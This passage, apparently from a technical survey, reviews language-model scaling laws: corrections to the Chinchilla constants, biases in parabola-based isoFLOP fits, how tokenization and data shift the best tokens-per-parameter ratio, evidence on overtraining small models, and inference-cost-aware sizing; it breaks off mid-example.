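The DeepMind team never released the raw results of its isoFLOP runs, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes, so Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered them from a published scatter plot. Each point's position gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. The colour scale had 256 shades, so they could read the loss only to about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs, excluded five that had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and oddly high losses, and fitted the five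 constants of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to the other 240.

The constants from the reanalysis differ from the published ones mainly in the token term, where the exponent β rises from 0.285 to 0.366. The exponent α hardly changes. This affects the best model size, which is N* = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C / 6)^(β/(α+β)). For Chinchilla's own budget of C = 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs, C / 6 is 9.8 × 10²².

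1. With the published constants, αA / βB is 1.20 and the two powers are 1.61 and 0.452. The result is 1.34 × 2.42 × 10¹⁰, or 32.5 billion parameters. That leaves compute for 3.0 trillion tokens, or 93 per parameter.
2. With the refitted constants, αA / βB is 0.220 and the powers are 1.40 and 0.513. The result is 0.120 × 6.10 × 10¹¹, or 73 billion parameters, with 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 per parameter.

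The refit agrees with the model that DeepMind actually trained, and the published surface doesn't.

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the error to two causes. The first was rounding. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated β as 0.2849, a value that survives in comments in their paper's source file, but they printed 0.28, which inflates the token penalty by about 13% for a run of 100 billion tokens. The second was that the fitting program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of summing them. This made each improvement so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. One of the 2022 study's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains why Hoffmann and colleagues reported an implausibly narrow confidence interval for the exponent of model size, from 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required some 600,000 training runs.

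The table compares the fits. The last column uses the constants Besiroglu and colleagues obtained when they kept the five outlier runs.

| | Published, rounded | Published, unrounded | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, all 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 1.89 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.0 | 463.3 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.345 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085 | 12,530 |
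| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.452 |
| Best size at Chinchilla's budget | 32.5 billion | 41 billion | 73 billion | 124 billion |
| Best number of tokens | 3.0 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 0.79 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 93 | 59 | 18 | 6 |
| Tokens per parameter at 10²⁰ FLOPs | 40 | 28 | 23 | 20 |

Stopping early raises the ratio from 18 to 59, and rounding raises it from 59 to 93. For the fit in the last column, Besiroglu and colleagues quote 25.6 tokens per parameter, which they consider consistent with the rule of 20. But β is well above α in that fit, so the best ratio falls as compute grows, and at Chinchilla's budget the constants give only about 6. The fit is also very loose, with a standard error for B about five times as large as B itself, but it shows that five odd runs out of 245 can change the answer by a factor of three.

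In the bottom row, the budget is 10²⁰ FLOPs, which is in the middle of the range that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, and both refits give 20 to 23 tokens per parameter. They disagree only when extrapolated to budgets thousands of times larger. Besiroglu and colleagues put the plausible range at 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for models trained with 10²⁶ FLOPs or more.

If the 240-run refit is right, using the wrong constants to choose a model of 32.5 billion parameters trained on 3.0 trillion tokens would have given a loss only about 0.007 above the best possible at that compute budget. But loss falls so slowly with compute that a developer could have reached the same loss with about 20% less compute by choosing the best size.

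### An ambiguity in the parameter counts

Hoffmann and colleagues' figures for model size are also ambiguous. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) compared the parameter counts listed for 50 models with counts calculated from the models' listed widths and depths. The standard formula's counts differed from the listed ones for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%. A variant of the formula with five units of attention weights instead of the usual four matched 44 of them. Nobody outside DeepMind knows which counts went into the original fits.

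The choice of counts makes little difference. Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the recovered data with all three sets, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time. The ratio fell by about 1.2 tokens per parameter for every tenfold increase in compute with the counts as listed, and by about 0.6 with the standard formula.

They then deliberately distorted the counts to see what would change the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor shifted the ratio but kept it constant across budgets. Random noise mostly widened the error bars. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters seriously distorted the result, because it changes small models proportionally much more than large ones and so tilts the whole trend. Leaving out the vocabulary table is roughly this kind of error, which is why it misled Kaplan and colleagues so badly.

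These tests are reassuring about the parameter counts. But they use the same recovered data as Besiroglu and colleagues and assume the same formula, so they can't show whether the formula is right or whether another corpus would give a different ratio.

### Why parabolas mislead

The popular isoFLOP method avoids the fitting problems of the third method, but Czech and colleagues showed that it is biased even on noise-free data.

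The bias comes from fitting a parabola, which is symmetrical, to an isoFLOP curve that may not be. As model size increases along the curve, the size penalty falls at a rate set by α and the token penalty rises at a rate set by β. If the two exponents are equal, the curve is symmetrical around its minimum when plotted against the logarithm of model size, and the parabola's minimum matches it exactly. If α is larger than β, the curve is steeper on the small-model side, so the parabola's minimum shifts towards larger models and fewer tokens.

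To measure the effect, Czech and colleagues generated loss values from the published Chinchilla surface and fitted parabolas to them. The method underestimated the best number of tokens by 0.3% when model sizes ranged from half to twice the best size, and by 5% when they ranged from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size. On a surface where α was three times β, the errors for the same two ranges were 1.7% and 23%. The percentage error is the same at every budget, so it changes the ratio by a constant factor and leaves the exponents correct.

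A second bias comes from which model sizes researchers test. They don't know the best size in advance, so the sizes they try often lie mostly to one side of it. The parabola then fits a lopsided piece of the curve and misplaces the lowest point. The exponent still comes out right if the grid is off by the same factor at every compute budget, but if the offset changes as the budget grows, the exponent is wrong too, and the error grows with extrapolation. In simulations that combined a changing offset with unequal exponents, the error in the best number of tokens reached 35%.

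Czech and colleagues then looked at a real case, Meta's Llama 3. They read the individual runs off a published figure and fitted parabolas, which reproduced Meta's reported exponent for tokens, 0.537. At the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs that Meta spent on its largest model, the parabolas gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the surface did. With compute fixed, 60% more tokens means a model 62% as large, so the ratio of tokens to parameters was about 2.6 times too high. The effect on compute was much smaller. A developer could have reached the same loss with 6.5% less compute, which Czech and colleagues value at $1.4 million, with a range of $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

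Most of this error came from the design of the experiment. The Llama 3 surface has nearly equal exponents, and a simulation of it with a drifting grid wasted only 0.2% of the budget. After Czech and colleagues removed the runs that were badly off-centre and the budgets where the curve was too flat to locate a minimum, the parabolas and the surface fit gave almost the same answer. The parabola method works tolerably well with careful data, but published grids are often less careful. In the recovered Chinchilla data, such filtering reduced the gap between the two methods from the equivalent of 38% of the budget to 12.5%.

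They propose a better way to carry out Hoffmann and colleagues' third method. Fitting five constants at once is hard because the loss is extremely sensitive to the exponents α and β and barely sensitive to A and B, so a program can stop when the exponents look settled but A and B are still wrong. For any given α and β, however, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds their best values directly and the program only has to search over the exponents. In noisy simulations with a badly placed grid, the worst error in the exponent of model size was 34% with this approach, against 716% with parabolas. Hoffmann and colleagues' own version of the third method, when run to completion from many starting points, did almost as well, with a worst error of 44%.

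### Whether the formula itself is right

All of these corrections assume that the loss is the sum of one penalty for model size and another for training tokens, which implies that the benefit of a larger model doesn't depend on how much text it trains on. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Skaling* on the 404 runs in the public Farseer set and 134 of their own. They estimated the benefit of extra parameters directly from the measured losses, without assuming a formula, and found that it grows with the number of tokens. Enlarging the model and the text together therefore lowers the loss by more than a plain sum predicts.

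The sum of the two penalties works well in the middle of a grid and fails at the corners, where a model has very many or very few tokens for its size. Those corners matter most for overtraining. Videau and colleagues raised the sum to a power, k, before adding E, which gives the Chinchilla formula when k is 1. On the two grids, they found k values between 0.31 and 0.45, and the average error on runs with more tokens than any used in the fit fell by more than half. On the recovered Chinchilla data, k was much closer to 1 and the new formula did no better than the old one, possibly because most of those runs lie near the balance point, where the two formulas are hard to tell apart.

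For large models, the new formula gives a different best ratio of tokens to parameters, but whether that ratio rises or falls with compute depends on the data. On the Farseer data it falls as compute grows, and ten times beyond the data the two formulas give ratios that differ by about a factor of ten. On Videau and colleagues' own grid it rises with compute.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) also gets a different ratio, 36 tokens per parameter, by fitting another formula to the recovered Chinchilla data. Its exponents, though, are almost the same as Hoffmann and colleagues', at 0.51 for model size and 0.49 for tokens.

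### How the text changes the ratio

Hoffmann and colleagues obtained the 20:1 ratio with one corpus and one vocabulary. On two newer web corpora, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a best ratio of only 10 to 12 tokens per parameter. The ratio stayed in that range across compute budgets and was similar for every data selection method.

Part of the difference may be the size of a token. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues trained more than 1,300 models with many ways of cutting text into tokens. For English, the best ratio stayed close to 60 bytes of text per parameter whichever way they cut it. (A byte is roughly one English character, and they left the vocabulary tables out of the parameter count.) In tokens per parameter, that comes to:

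| Way of cutting English text | Bytes per token | Tokens per parameter at 60 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 1.01 | 59 |
| Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens | 4.57 | 13 |
| A vocabulary that allows tokens of several words | 6.16 | 10 |

By this measure, 20 tokens per parameter is right only if tokens average three bytes. Hoffmann and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 32,000, and small vocabularies tend to produce shorter tokens, so longer tokens probably explain some of the drop from 20 to between 10 and 13.

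The best ratio also depends on the language of the training text. In models trained on a single language with 10²⁰ FLOPs, it was 58 bytes per parameter for French, 62 for English, 76 for Arabic and 96 for Russian. Languages that need more bytes to express the same content generally had higher ratios. Padding English text with dummy bytes to double its length raised its best ratio from 62 to 91.

Researchers disagree about the effect of data quality. Czech and colleagues list the exponents for model size that the Chinese company DeepSeek got by fitting isoFLOP curves on several corpora: 0.450 on an early version of its own corpus, 0.524 on a later version and 0.578 on OpenWebText2. DeepSeek attributed the high figure to the quality of OpenWebText2, the idea being that a model learns more from each token of clean text, so it needs fewer tokens and more of the compute should go to model size.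 Porian and colleagues got only 0.518 on the same corpus. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs went through it more than once, since it has only about 30 billion tokens, and a model learns less from repeated tokens than from new ones. Nobody has yet settled the question by varying quality alone at large scale. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) adds a term for data quality to the Chinchilla formula, on the grounds that filtering out noisy text lets a model reach the same loss with less compute.

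The best balance between model size and training data also depends on the network's design. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) tested three designs, training models of seven sizes at five ratios from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter for each. The exponent for model size was 0.46 for an ordinary transformer, 0.49 for a design that replaces some of the attention layers and 0.55 for one that replaces them all.

### What a developer can rely on

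The best-supported part of the result is that parameters and tokens should grow at similar rates. In the studies of ordinary transformers on web text that Czech and colleagues collected, excluding the 2020 study, the best model size grows as compute raised to a power between about 0.45 and 0.58. That range is wide enough to matter in extrapolation. If the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter at some budget, then with a thousand times the compute an exponent of 0.45 would raise it to 40, and one of 0.58 would lower it to about 7. The 2020 exponent of 0.73 would lower it to 0.8, far below either figure.

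The number 20 is much more of a convention. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as "an empirical calibration" anchored on real runs, rather than a value that follows cleanly from the fitted constants. It is specific to a particular corpus and vocabulary, and a different formula gives 36 on the same data. A developer with a modern vocabulary might do better to start from about 12 tokens, or 60 bytes of English, per parameter and then run a small grid on the text they intend to use.

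Precision in the ratio is worth less than the amount of argument about it might suggest. On the surface that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to 240 runs, these are the shares of Chinchilla's budget that a developer would waste by choosing a different ratio:

| Tokens per parameter | Model size | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 billion | 14% |
| 10 | 99 billion | 3% |
| 20 | 70 billion | under 0.1% |
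| 40 | 49 billion | 5% |
| 80 | 35 billion | 17% |

A developer can miss the best ratio by a factor of two in either direction and lose at most about 5% of the compute. Training at 80 tokens per parameter loses 17%, but the model is half the size of one trained at the best ratio with the same compute.

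## Training runs far past the balance point on fresh text

A base model of fixed size keeps improving when it is trained on many more fresh tokens than is compute-optimal. The main controlled study found this up to 640 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio tested. Each tenfold increase in tokens lowers the loss only about half as much as the one before, and the loss approaches a floor that depends on the model's size. However, some very small models got worse late in training, and scores on a few unusual tasks fall as training continues.

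### A grid built for overtraining

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula mostly to runs near the balance point, and Gadre and colleagues set out to test it far past that point. Gadre's group first trained 435 models of 10 to 500 million parameters, all near 20 tokens per parameter, to find good settings for width, depth, batch size and warmup. From these they chose four designs, with 11, 79, 154 and 411 million parameters.

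They trained each design at eight ratios, doubling from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter, on each of three corpora: C4 (138 billion tokens), RefinedWeb (600 billion) and RedPajama (1.15 trillion). C4 had too little text for one run, which left 95 of a possible 96. On each corpus they also trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, the same model at the highest ratio the corpus allowed without repeating text, and a model of 6.9 billion parameters at 20. This brought the total to 104 models.

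In the most important run, Gadre and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 900 billion RedPajama tokens. That is about 640 tokens per parameter, 32 times the usual 20. They tuned their settings only at the usual ratio, so a developer who tuned for long runs might do somewhat better.

### Predicting a long run from short ones

Gadre and colleagues started from the 2022 formula, L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β, and assumed that α and β are equal. Writing M for tokens per parameter, they substituted N = √(C / 6M) and D = √(CM / 6), which gives

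L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η

where η is half of α. The ratio M affects only the bracket. If the formula is right, ten times the compute should therefore remove the same share of the avoidable loss (the part above E) at any fixed ratio. The small models behaved this way: on logarithmic scales, the lines for ratios from 20 to 640 were roughly parallel. The fitted η was 0.121 on C4, 0.127 on RefinedWeb and 0.136 on RedPajama, so ten times the compute removes 24% to 27% of the avoidable loss.

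They fitted the four constants to only five runs: the four small designs at 20 tokens per parameter and the smallest design at 320. These runs took 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs in total, or about 100 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. The formula then predicted the loss of the 900-billion-token run, which took 300 times as much compute, to within 0.7%. The error for the 6.9-billion-parameter RedPajama model was also 0.7%.

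Differences in loss are small, so the 0.7% error is best compared with the gain from overtraining. By the fitted constants, going from 28 billion to 900 billion tokens lowers the 1.4-billion-parameter model's loss by about 0.25. The prediction was off by about 0.02, or 7% of that gain. This is a strong result for a fit that included only one overtrained run, of a model with 11 million parameters.

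The formula's 0.7% error was on held-out C4 text. On held-out text from RedPajama itself, its prediction for the same run was off by 15.4%, and the model did better than predicted. Gadre and colleagues suspect that a model trained on so much of one corpus has seen near-copies of the test passages. If so, testing overtrained models on text from their own corpus overstates how well they handle new text. Predictions for models trained on C4, which is filtered for English, were also often poor on programming languages, though they were reliable on German.

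The fit also predicts the balance point poorly. Its constants imply that the best ratio is between 3 and 8 tokens per parameter, depending on the corpus, but the actual runs at 5 fell off the trend, and those between 10 and 80 were all close to the best. The five runs used in the fit all had ratios of at least 20.

### Why each tenfold increase buys less

With model size N fixed, increasing the number of training tokens D reduces only the last term of L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β. The RedPajama fit gives β = 0.272, so training on ten times as many tokens multiplies that term by 10^−0.272, or about 0.53. The next tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.53 again, which lowers the loss by only about half as much as the first increase did.

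The table applies that fit to a model of 1.4 billion parameters. The last column repeats the calculation with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues obtained from 240 Chinchilla runs. The two fits predict losses on different text, so only the gains are comparable.

| Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size penalty | Token penalty | Predicted loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase | Same gain, refitted Chinchilla constants |
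|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 billion | 20 | 0.540 | 0.414 | 2.795 | | |
| 280 billion | 200 | 0.540 | 0.221 | 2.602 | 0.193 | 0.179 |
| 2.8 trillion | 2,000 | 0.540 | 0.118 | 2.499 | 0.103 | 0.077 |
| 28 trillion | 20,000 | 0.540 | 0.063 | 2.444 | 0.055 | 0.033 |
| Unlimited | | 0.540 | 0 | 2.380 | | |

The two fits give nearly the same result for the first tenfold increase and then diverge, because a larger β makes the token penalty shrink faster. Rows beyond 640 tokens per parameter are extrapolations. Some released models are already in that range, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*.

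The gains in the table are relative to the same model stopped earlier. A larger model would have reached a lower loss with the same compute. With the compute in the second row, the formula gives a loss of 2.54 for a model of 4.4 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 2.60 for the overtrained model. With the compute in the third row, it gives 2.35 for a model of 14 billion parameters, compared with 2.50, so the gap widens with further overtraining.

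Guo (2024), in *More Compute Is What You Need*, argues that how training compute is split between parameters and tokens hardly matters. For released models from several developers, Guo plotted how well each one compresses text against the logarithm of its training compute, and the points fell close to a straight line over more than three orders of magnitude of compute. Guo also notes that Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute to train.

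This evidence is weak because the models differ in much besides their tokens per parameter. The RedPajama surface predicts a loss of about 2.16 for a model with Llama 2 70B's size and training tokens, clearly lower than the 2.25 or so it predicts for one with Llama 3 8B's. Both models are far outside the range of the fit, but most likely better text and methods closed the gap for the newer model. Guo acknowledges that the proposed law leaves out data quality.

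### From loss to benchmark scores

Gadre and colleagues link the average error over their 17 tasks to the loss on held-out C4 text with this formula:

Error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Since perplexity is e^L, this is a power law in perplexity. For models trained on RedPajama, ε is 0.857, k is 2.21 and γ is 0.715. Equal cuts in loss reduce the average error slightly more as the loss falls. Cutting the loss by 0.1 lowers the error by about 2.1 percentage points at a loss of 2.8 and by 2.8 points at a loss of 2.4. This only slightly offsets the shrinking reductions in loss from longer training. For the model in the table, the formula gives an average error of 55.7% at 28 billion tokens, 51.3% at 280 billion, 48.7% at 2.8 trillion and 47.2% at 28 trillion, with a floor of 45.4%.

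To test the two formulas together, they added a 1.4-billion-parameter run at 20 tokens per parameter to the second fit, which brought the fit's total compute to 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The prediction for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which took 20 times as much compute as the fit, was within 0.05% of the true average error on RedPajama, 0.14% on C4 and 2.9% on RefinedWeb. Without the added run, the RedPajama prediction is off by 10.6%, so the 0.05% is probably partly luck.

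The benchmark prediction for the heavily overtrained model was off by 3.6%, or nearly 2 percentage points, while the predicted gain from overtraining it is only about 6 points. Benchmark gains are therefore much less certain than gains in loss.

Averaging hides large misses on single tasks. For the 6.9-billion-parameter models, the predicted error was off by 26% to 82% on HellaSwag, depending on the corpus, and by about 15% on LAMBADA for all three corpora. The 17 tasks are also the easier part of a set of 46, because Gadre and colleagues kept a task only if at least one model of 154 million parameters beat random guessing by 10 points. Among the 29 dropped tasks, scores on a set of mathematics questions stayed close to chance. Even within the 17, scores on one test of computer-science algorithms changed in steps.

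*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) attributes such steps to a loss threshold. On some tasks, models do no better than random guessing until their loss falls below that threshold, whatever their size or number of training tokens. Together with the floor in the table, this implies that some abilities may be out of reach for a small model however long it trains. On the RedPajama surface, the 1.4-billion-parameter model can't get below a loss of 2.38, while a 6.9-billion-parameter model has a floor of about 2.19. The larger model could therefore eventually pass a task with a threshold of 2.3 that the smaller one never could.

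The relation between loss and scores also depends on the training corpus. Models trained on C4 had the lowest loss on C4 text, but not always the lowest error on the tasks. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* uses a model's training loss to predict its loss on a task, rather than its error rate. A shifted power law links the two losses, and it remained accurate at 20 times the compute used to fit it.

None of the 46 tasks requires a model to write out a long solution. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues tested tasks that do in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025). They used Pythia, a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on up to 300 billion tokens. They gave saved checkpoints 128 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, and counted a problem as solved if at least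 one of k attempts was right. The negative logarithm of the pass rate fitted the same kind of formula as the loss, with a constant, a size penalty and a token penalty, so gains from extra tokens should fade here too.

They also derived how much compute a poor balance wastes. If r is the model's size divided by the best size for its budget, and both penalties shrink with the same exponent β, the avoidable part of the score grows by a factor of

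Φ = (r^−β + r^β) / 2

and the run is worth only Φ^(−2/β) of its actual compute. Take a model a quarter of the best size, trained on four times the best number of tokens. Their compute fits for GSM8K correspond to a β of about 0.24 with one attempt per problem and 0.75 with 10,000. The overtrained model is then worth about 63% of its compute in the first case and 29% in the second.

These numbers are rough because the two exponents may differ and the fits come from one family of models. Schaeffer and colleagues could predict the largest model well only when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of its compute.

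### Facts favour size, code favours text

Averages over tasks hide differences between skills. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) asked whether the best balance is the same for every skill. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. They measured the loss on the correct answer for 19 datasets of factual questions or computer code, and drew a separate isoFLOP curve for each dataset.

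Compared with the balance Meta had estimated for Llama 3 from ordinary validation loss, factual questions did best with larger models and less text, while code did best with smaller models and more text. Roberts and colleagues formed this hypothesis on half of the datasets and confirmed it on the other half. They estimated the best model sizes by fitting parabolas, which can misplace them, but they measured both skills on the same grid of models, so the difference between the two estimates is more reliable than either estimate alone.

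The training mixture was about 58% factual documents and 20% code, which could have caused the difference. To check, they varied the share of factual text from 22% to 85% and of code from 11% to 84%, training 16 models on each mixture at the smallest budget. Increasing the share of text on a skill moved that skill's best balance towards larger models. At equal shares, facts still needed more parameters than code. Their explanation, which they did not test directly, is that facts are harder to compress because a model can reuse the regularities of a programming language but has to store each fact separately.

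This suggests that, compared with a larger model trained with the same compute, an overtrained small model will fall further behind on factual recall than on code. Roberts and colleagues did not train far past the balance point, so nobody has measured how large this difference is.

The finding also weakens the case for any single balance point. The researchers tried three public sets of validation text. Results on the two drawn from web pages followed those for factual questions, and results on the third, made of code, followed those for code. On the standard mixture, the choice of validation set changed the best model size by over 30% at the smallest budget and by more than 10% at each of the three largest. On other mixtures at the smallest budget, the difference reached almost 50%.

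### Models that got worse

In the formula, extra tokens can never hurt. Some real models did get worse. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, measured the loss of the Pythia checkpoints on text from their training corpus. For models up to 410 million parameters, the loss fell, then rose again late in training. The scores of the 160-million-parameter model fell as well:

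| Test | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| StoryCloze, accuracy | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| SciQ, accuracy | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| ARC-Easy, accuracy | 46.5% | 43.2% |
| WikiText, perplexity (lower is better) | 30.5 | 33.4 |

The learning rate had not yet finished falling at the best checkpoint, so the true decline is probably larger.

Godey and colleagues attribute the rise in loss in small models to the last step of the network, which turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In small models this list is too short to express all the probability patterns that language requires. To test this, they trained restricted output layers on the internal lists of larger models. Predictions became noticeably worse when the layer could use fewer than about 1,000 independent directions, whatever the size of the model.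 In the small Pythia models, the output layer also changed abruptly at about the time the loss began to rise.

The restricted layers show that a narrow output limits a model, but the only evidence linking this limit to the late decline is the timing. Gadre and colleagues' three smallest designs also had internal lists of fewer than 1,000 numbers, yet their losses stayed predictable up to 640 tokens per parameter. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Gadre and colleagues also added a small penalty on large output scores, which may have helped. Models with billions of parameters usually have much wider internal lists, so this failure mainly concerns very small models.

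Larger models can lose ground on particular tasks while improving overall. McKenzie (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, presents 11 datasets, collected through a public contest, on which language models do worse as they scale up. The paper identifies four likely causes:

- The model repeats memorised text instead of following the prompt.
- It imitates undesirable patterns in its training text.
- It solves an easier task that resembles the real one.
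- Correct but misleading examples in the prompt point it the wrong way.

*Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) looked for the same effect over the course of training. It scored eight Pythia models on 12 such tasks at eight points between 4 billion and 300 billion tokens. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, got worse on eight of the tasks. In one task, models must complete a famous quotation with a changed ending, so that "Absence makes the heart grow" should end in "heavy". More training makes them more likely to answer with the familiar "fonder".

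A high ratio of tokens to parameters does not explain this drop in performance. After 300 billion tokens, the largest Pythia model had seen only 25 tokens per parameter, close to the balance point. On five of the tasks, performance fell more for larger models, although the smaller ones had seen far more tokens per parameter. Researchers also already knew that the tasks were troublesome.

The declines may not be permanent either. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that scores on six of 11 contest tasks recovered in large enough models, and that one worked example in the prompt removed the downward trend on all of them. Training a small model on more text without adding parameters may never produce this recovery.

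### Small base models

The largest model that Gadre and colleagues overtrained had 1.4 billion parameters, and they trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models only at 20 tokens per parameter. Newer work has tested higher ratios mainly in small models. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) reuses the checkpoints of Porian and colleagues and adds new ones at higher ratios, because the ratios it predicted to be best lay beyond the existing runs. Its models have 5 million to 901 million parameters, and its largest training budget, 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, is about 1/23,000 of Chinchilla's.

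Extrapolating from such runs to large models is risky. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller runs and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. Gadre and colleagues did extrapolate successfully to 300 times the compute, but the evidence comes from only a few large runs. Pooling data helps only partly, because each of the five published grids refitted in *Practical Scaling Laws*, including Gadre and colleagues', covers only some combinations of model size, distinct text and number of passes.

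The tests are also limited. Gadre and colleagues left MMLU out of their 17 tasks because their models scored close to chance on it. They tested every model without post-training, and they list as an open question whether the benefit of overtraining lasts through that stage.

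## Cost calculations: when a smaller, longer-trained model is the better purchase

A compute-optimal model has the lowest loss for its training budget, but its developer also pays every time someone uses it. A smaller model that performs equally well is cheaper to run. Past some volume of use, the savings cover the cost of the extra training the smaller model needed to match the larger one.

### Adding the cost of use

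Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned Hoffmann and colleagues' problem around. They fixed the loss and looked for the model that reaches it with the least compute, training and use together:

Total compute = 6ND + 2NS

S is the number of tokens the model will process for its users over its lifetime, including both their requests and its answers. The loss still follows the 2022 formula, L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β. Without use, the cheapest model is the one for which αA / N^α = βB / D^β. With use, the condition becomes

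αA / N^α = βB / D^β × (1 + S / 3D)

The 3 appears because training on one token takes as much compute as serving three. If users send far fewer tokens than the model trains on, the bracket is close to 1 and the compute-optimal model still needs the least compute overall. If S is three times D, running the model takes as much compute as training it and the bracket equals 2. The size penalty should then be twice as large relative to the token penalty, which means a smaller model trained on more text. The equation has no general closed-form solution, so Sardana and colleagues solved it numerically.

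Sardana and colleagues also did the calculation in money, because the number of operations is a poor guide to what a model costs to use. A chip does perhaps half the operations it is capable of during training, but may do as little as 1% when a model writes an answer, because the model produces one token at a time and the chip mostly waits for memory. They assumed 50% for training and for reading requests, 1% for writing answers, 2023 rental prices for Nvidia A100 chips, and requests of 70 tokens with answers of 215. On these assumptions, a served token costs four to five times as much as a training token, whereas counting operations alone would put it at a third as much.

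| Served tokens | Compute-optimal model | Least total compute | Saving | Least money | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 1 billion parameters, 27 billion tokens | 633 million, 47 billion | 9% | 327 million, 152 billion | 50% |
| 200 billion | 7 billion, 276 billion | 5.4 billion, 367 billion | 3% | 2.9 billion, 929 billion | 34% |
| 1 trillion | 13 billion, 577 billion | 8.3 billion, 967 billion | 9% | 4.3 billion, 3.1 trillion | 49% |
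| 5 trillion | 30 billion, 1.56 trillion | 16.4 billion, 3.27 trillion | 16% | 8.6 billion, 12.1 trillion | 58% |
| 10 trillion | 70 billion, 4.26 trillion | 41.6 billion, 7.92 trillion | 12% | 21.5 billion, 27 trillion | 54% |

(Two sizes in the paper's own tables, 6.33 million and 430 billion, are misprints for 633 million and 4.3 billion, as the totals beside them show.)

Sardana and colleagues estimate that developers should train a smaller model for longer once they expect about a billion requests, or roughly 285 billion tokens. This rule of thumb depends on the quality of the model. For a model as good as their 30-billion-parameter one, serving 10 trillion tokens reduced the best size to 13.6 billion parameters and saved 28% of the compute. For one as good as their 70-billion-parameter model, the same demand saved only 12%, because training made up a larger share of the compute.

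Sardana and colleagues used constants close to those published in 2022, which Besiroglu and colleagues later found to be wrong. As a result, the "compute-optimal" models in the table are trained on 27 to 61 tokens per parameter and cost more to train than they need to.

### Whether long runs behave as the formula predicts

The recommended training length in the cost columns reaches 1,400 tokens per parameter, far beyond the runs used to fit the 2022 Chinchilla formula. De Vries suggested in 2023 that a model smaller than about 30% of the compute-optimal size could never match the compute-optimal model's performance, however much text it was trained on.

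To check this, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on web text and code, without repeating any data. Few of the runs were very long. Only the smallest model, with 150 million parameters, was trained to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The 370-million-parameter model stopped at 1,000 and the 2.5-billion one at 500, and the 6-billion one had a single run at 20. In every series, the loss and the error on a broad set of benchmark tasks kept falling. The researchers saw no sign of a critical size.

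The formula did less well. They fitted its five constants to the runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, then refitted them with longer and longer runs included, and the curve became flatter as more long runs were added. For the 150-million-parameter model, the first fit predicts that going from 100 to 10,000 tokens per parameter lowers the loss by about 0.56, while the fit to all 47 runs predicts about 0.33. (Both figures are approximate because the constants are printed to two decimal places.) Even the fit to all 47 runs matched the smallest model's longest runs badly. Scaling laws fitted near the balance point therefore tend to overestimate the gain from very long training, which makes small models look like a better choice than they are.

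This seems to conflict with the accurate prediction Gadre and colleagues made for their longest run, but their fit included one heavily overtrained model, and the longest run used 640 tokens per parameter, well short of 10,000.

### A worked example

Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, is a good test case. Besiroglu and colleagues obtained the constants below from 240 of the 2022 runs.

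1. The predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.173 + 0.032 = 2.022. Of the avoidable 0.205, nearly all is the size penalty.
2. Training took 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs.
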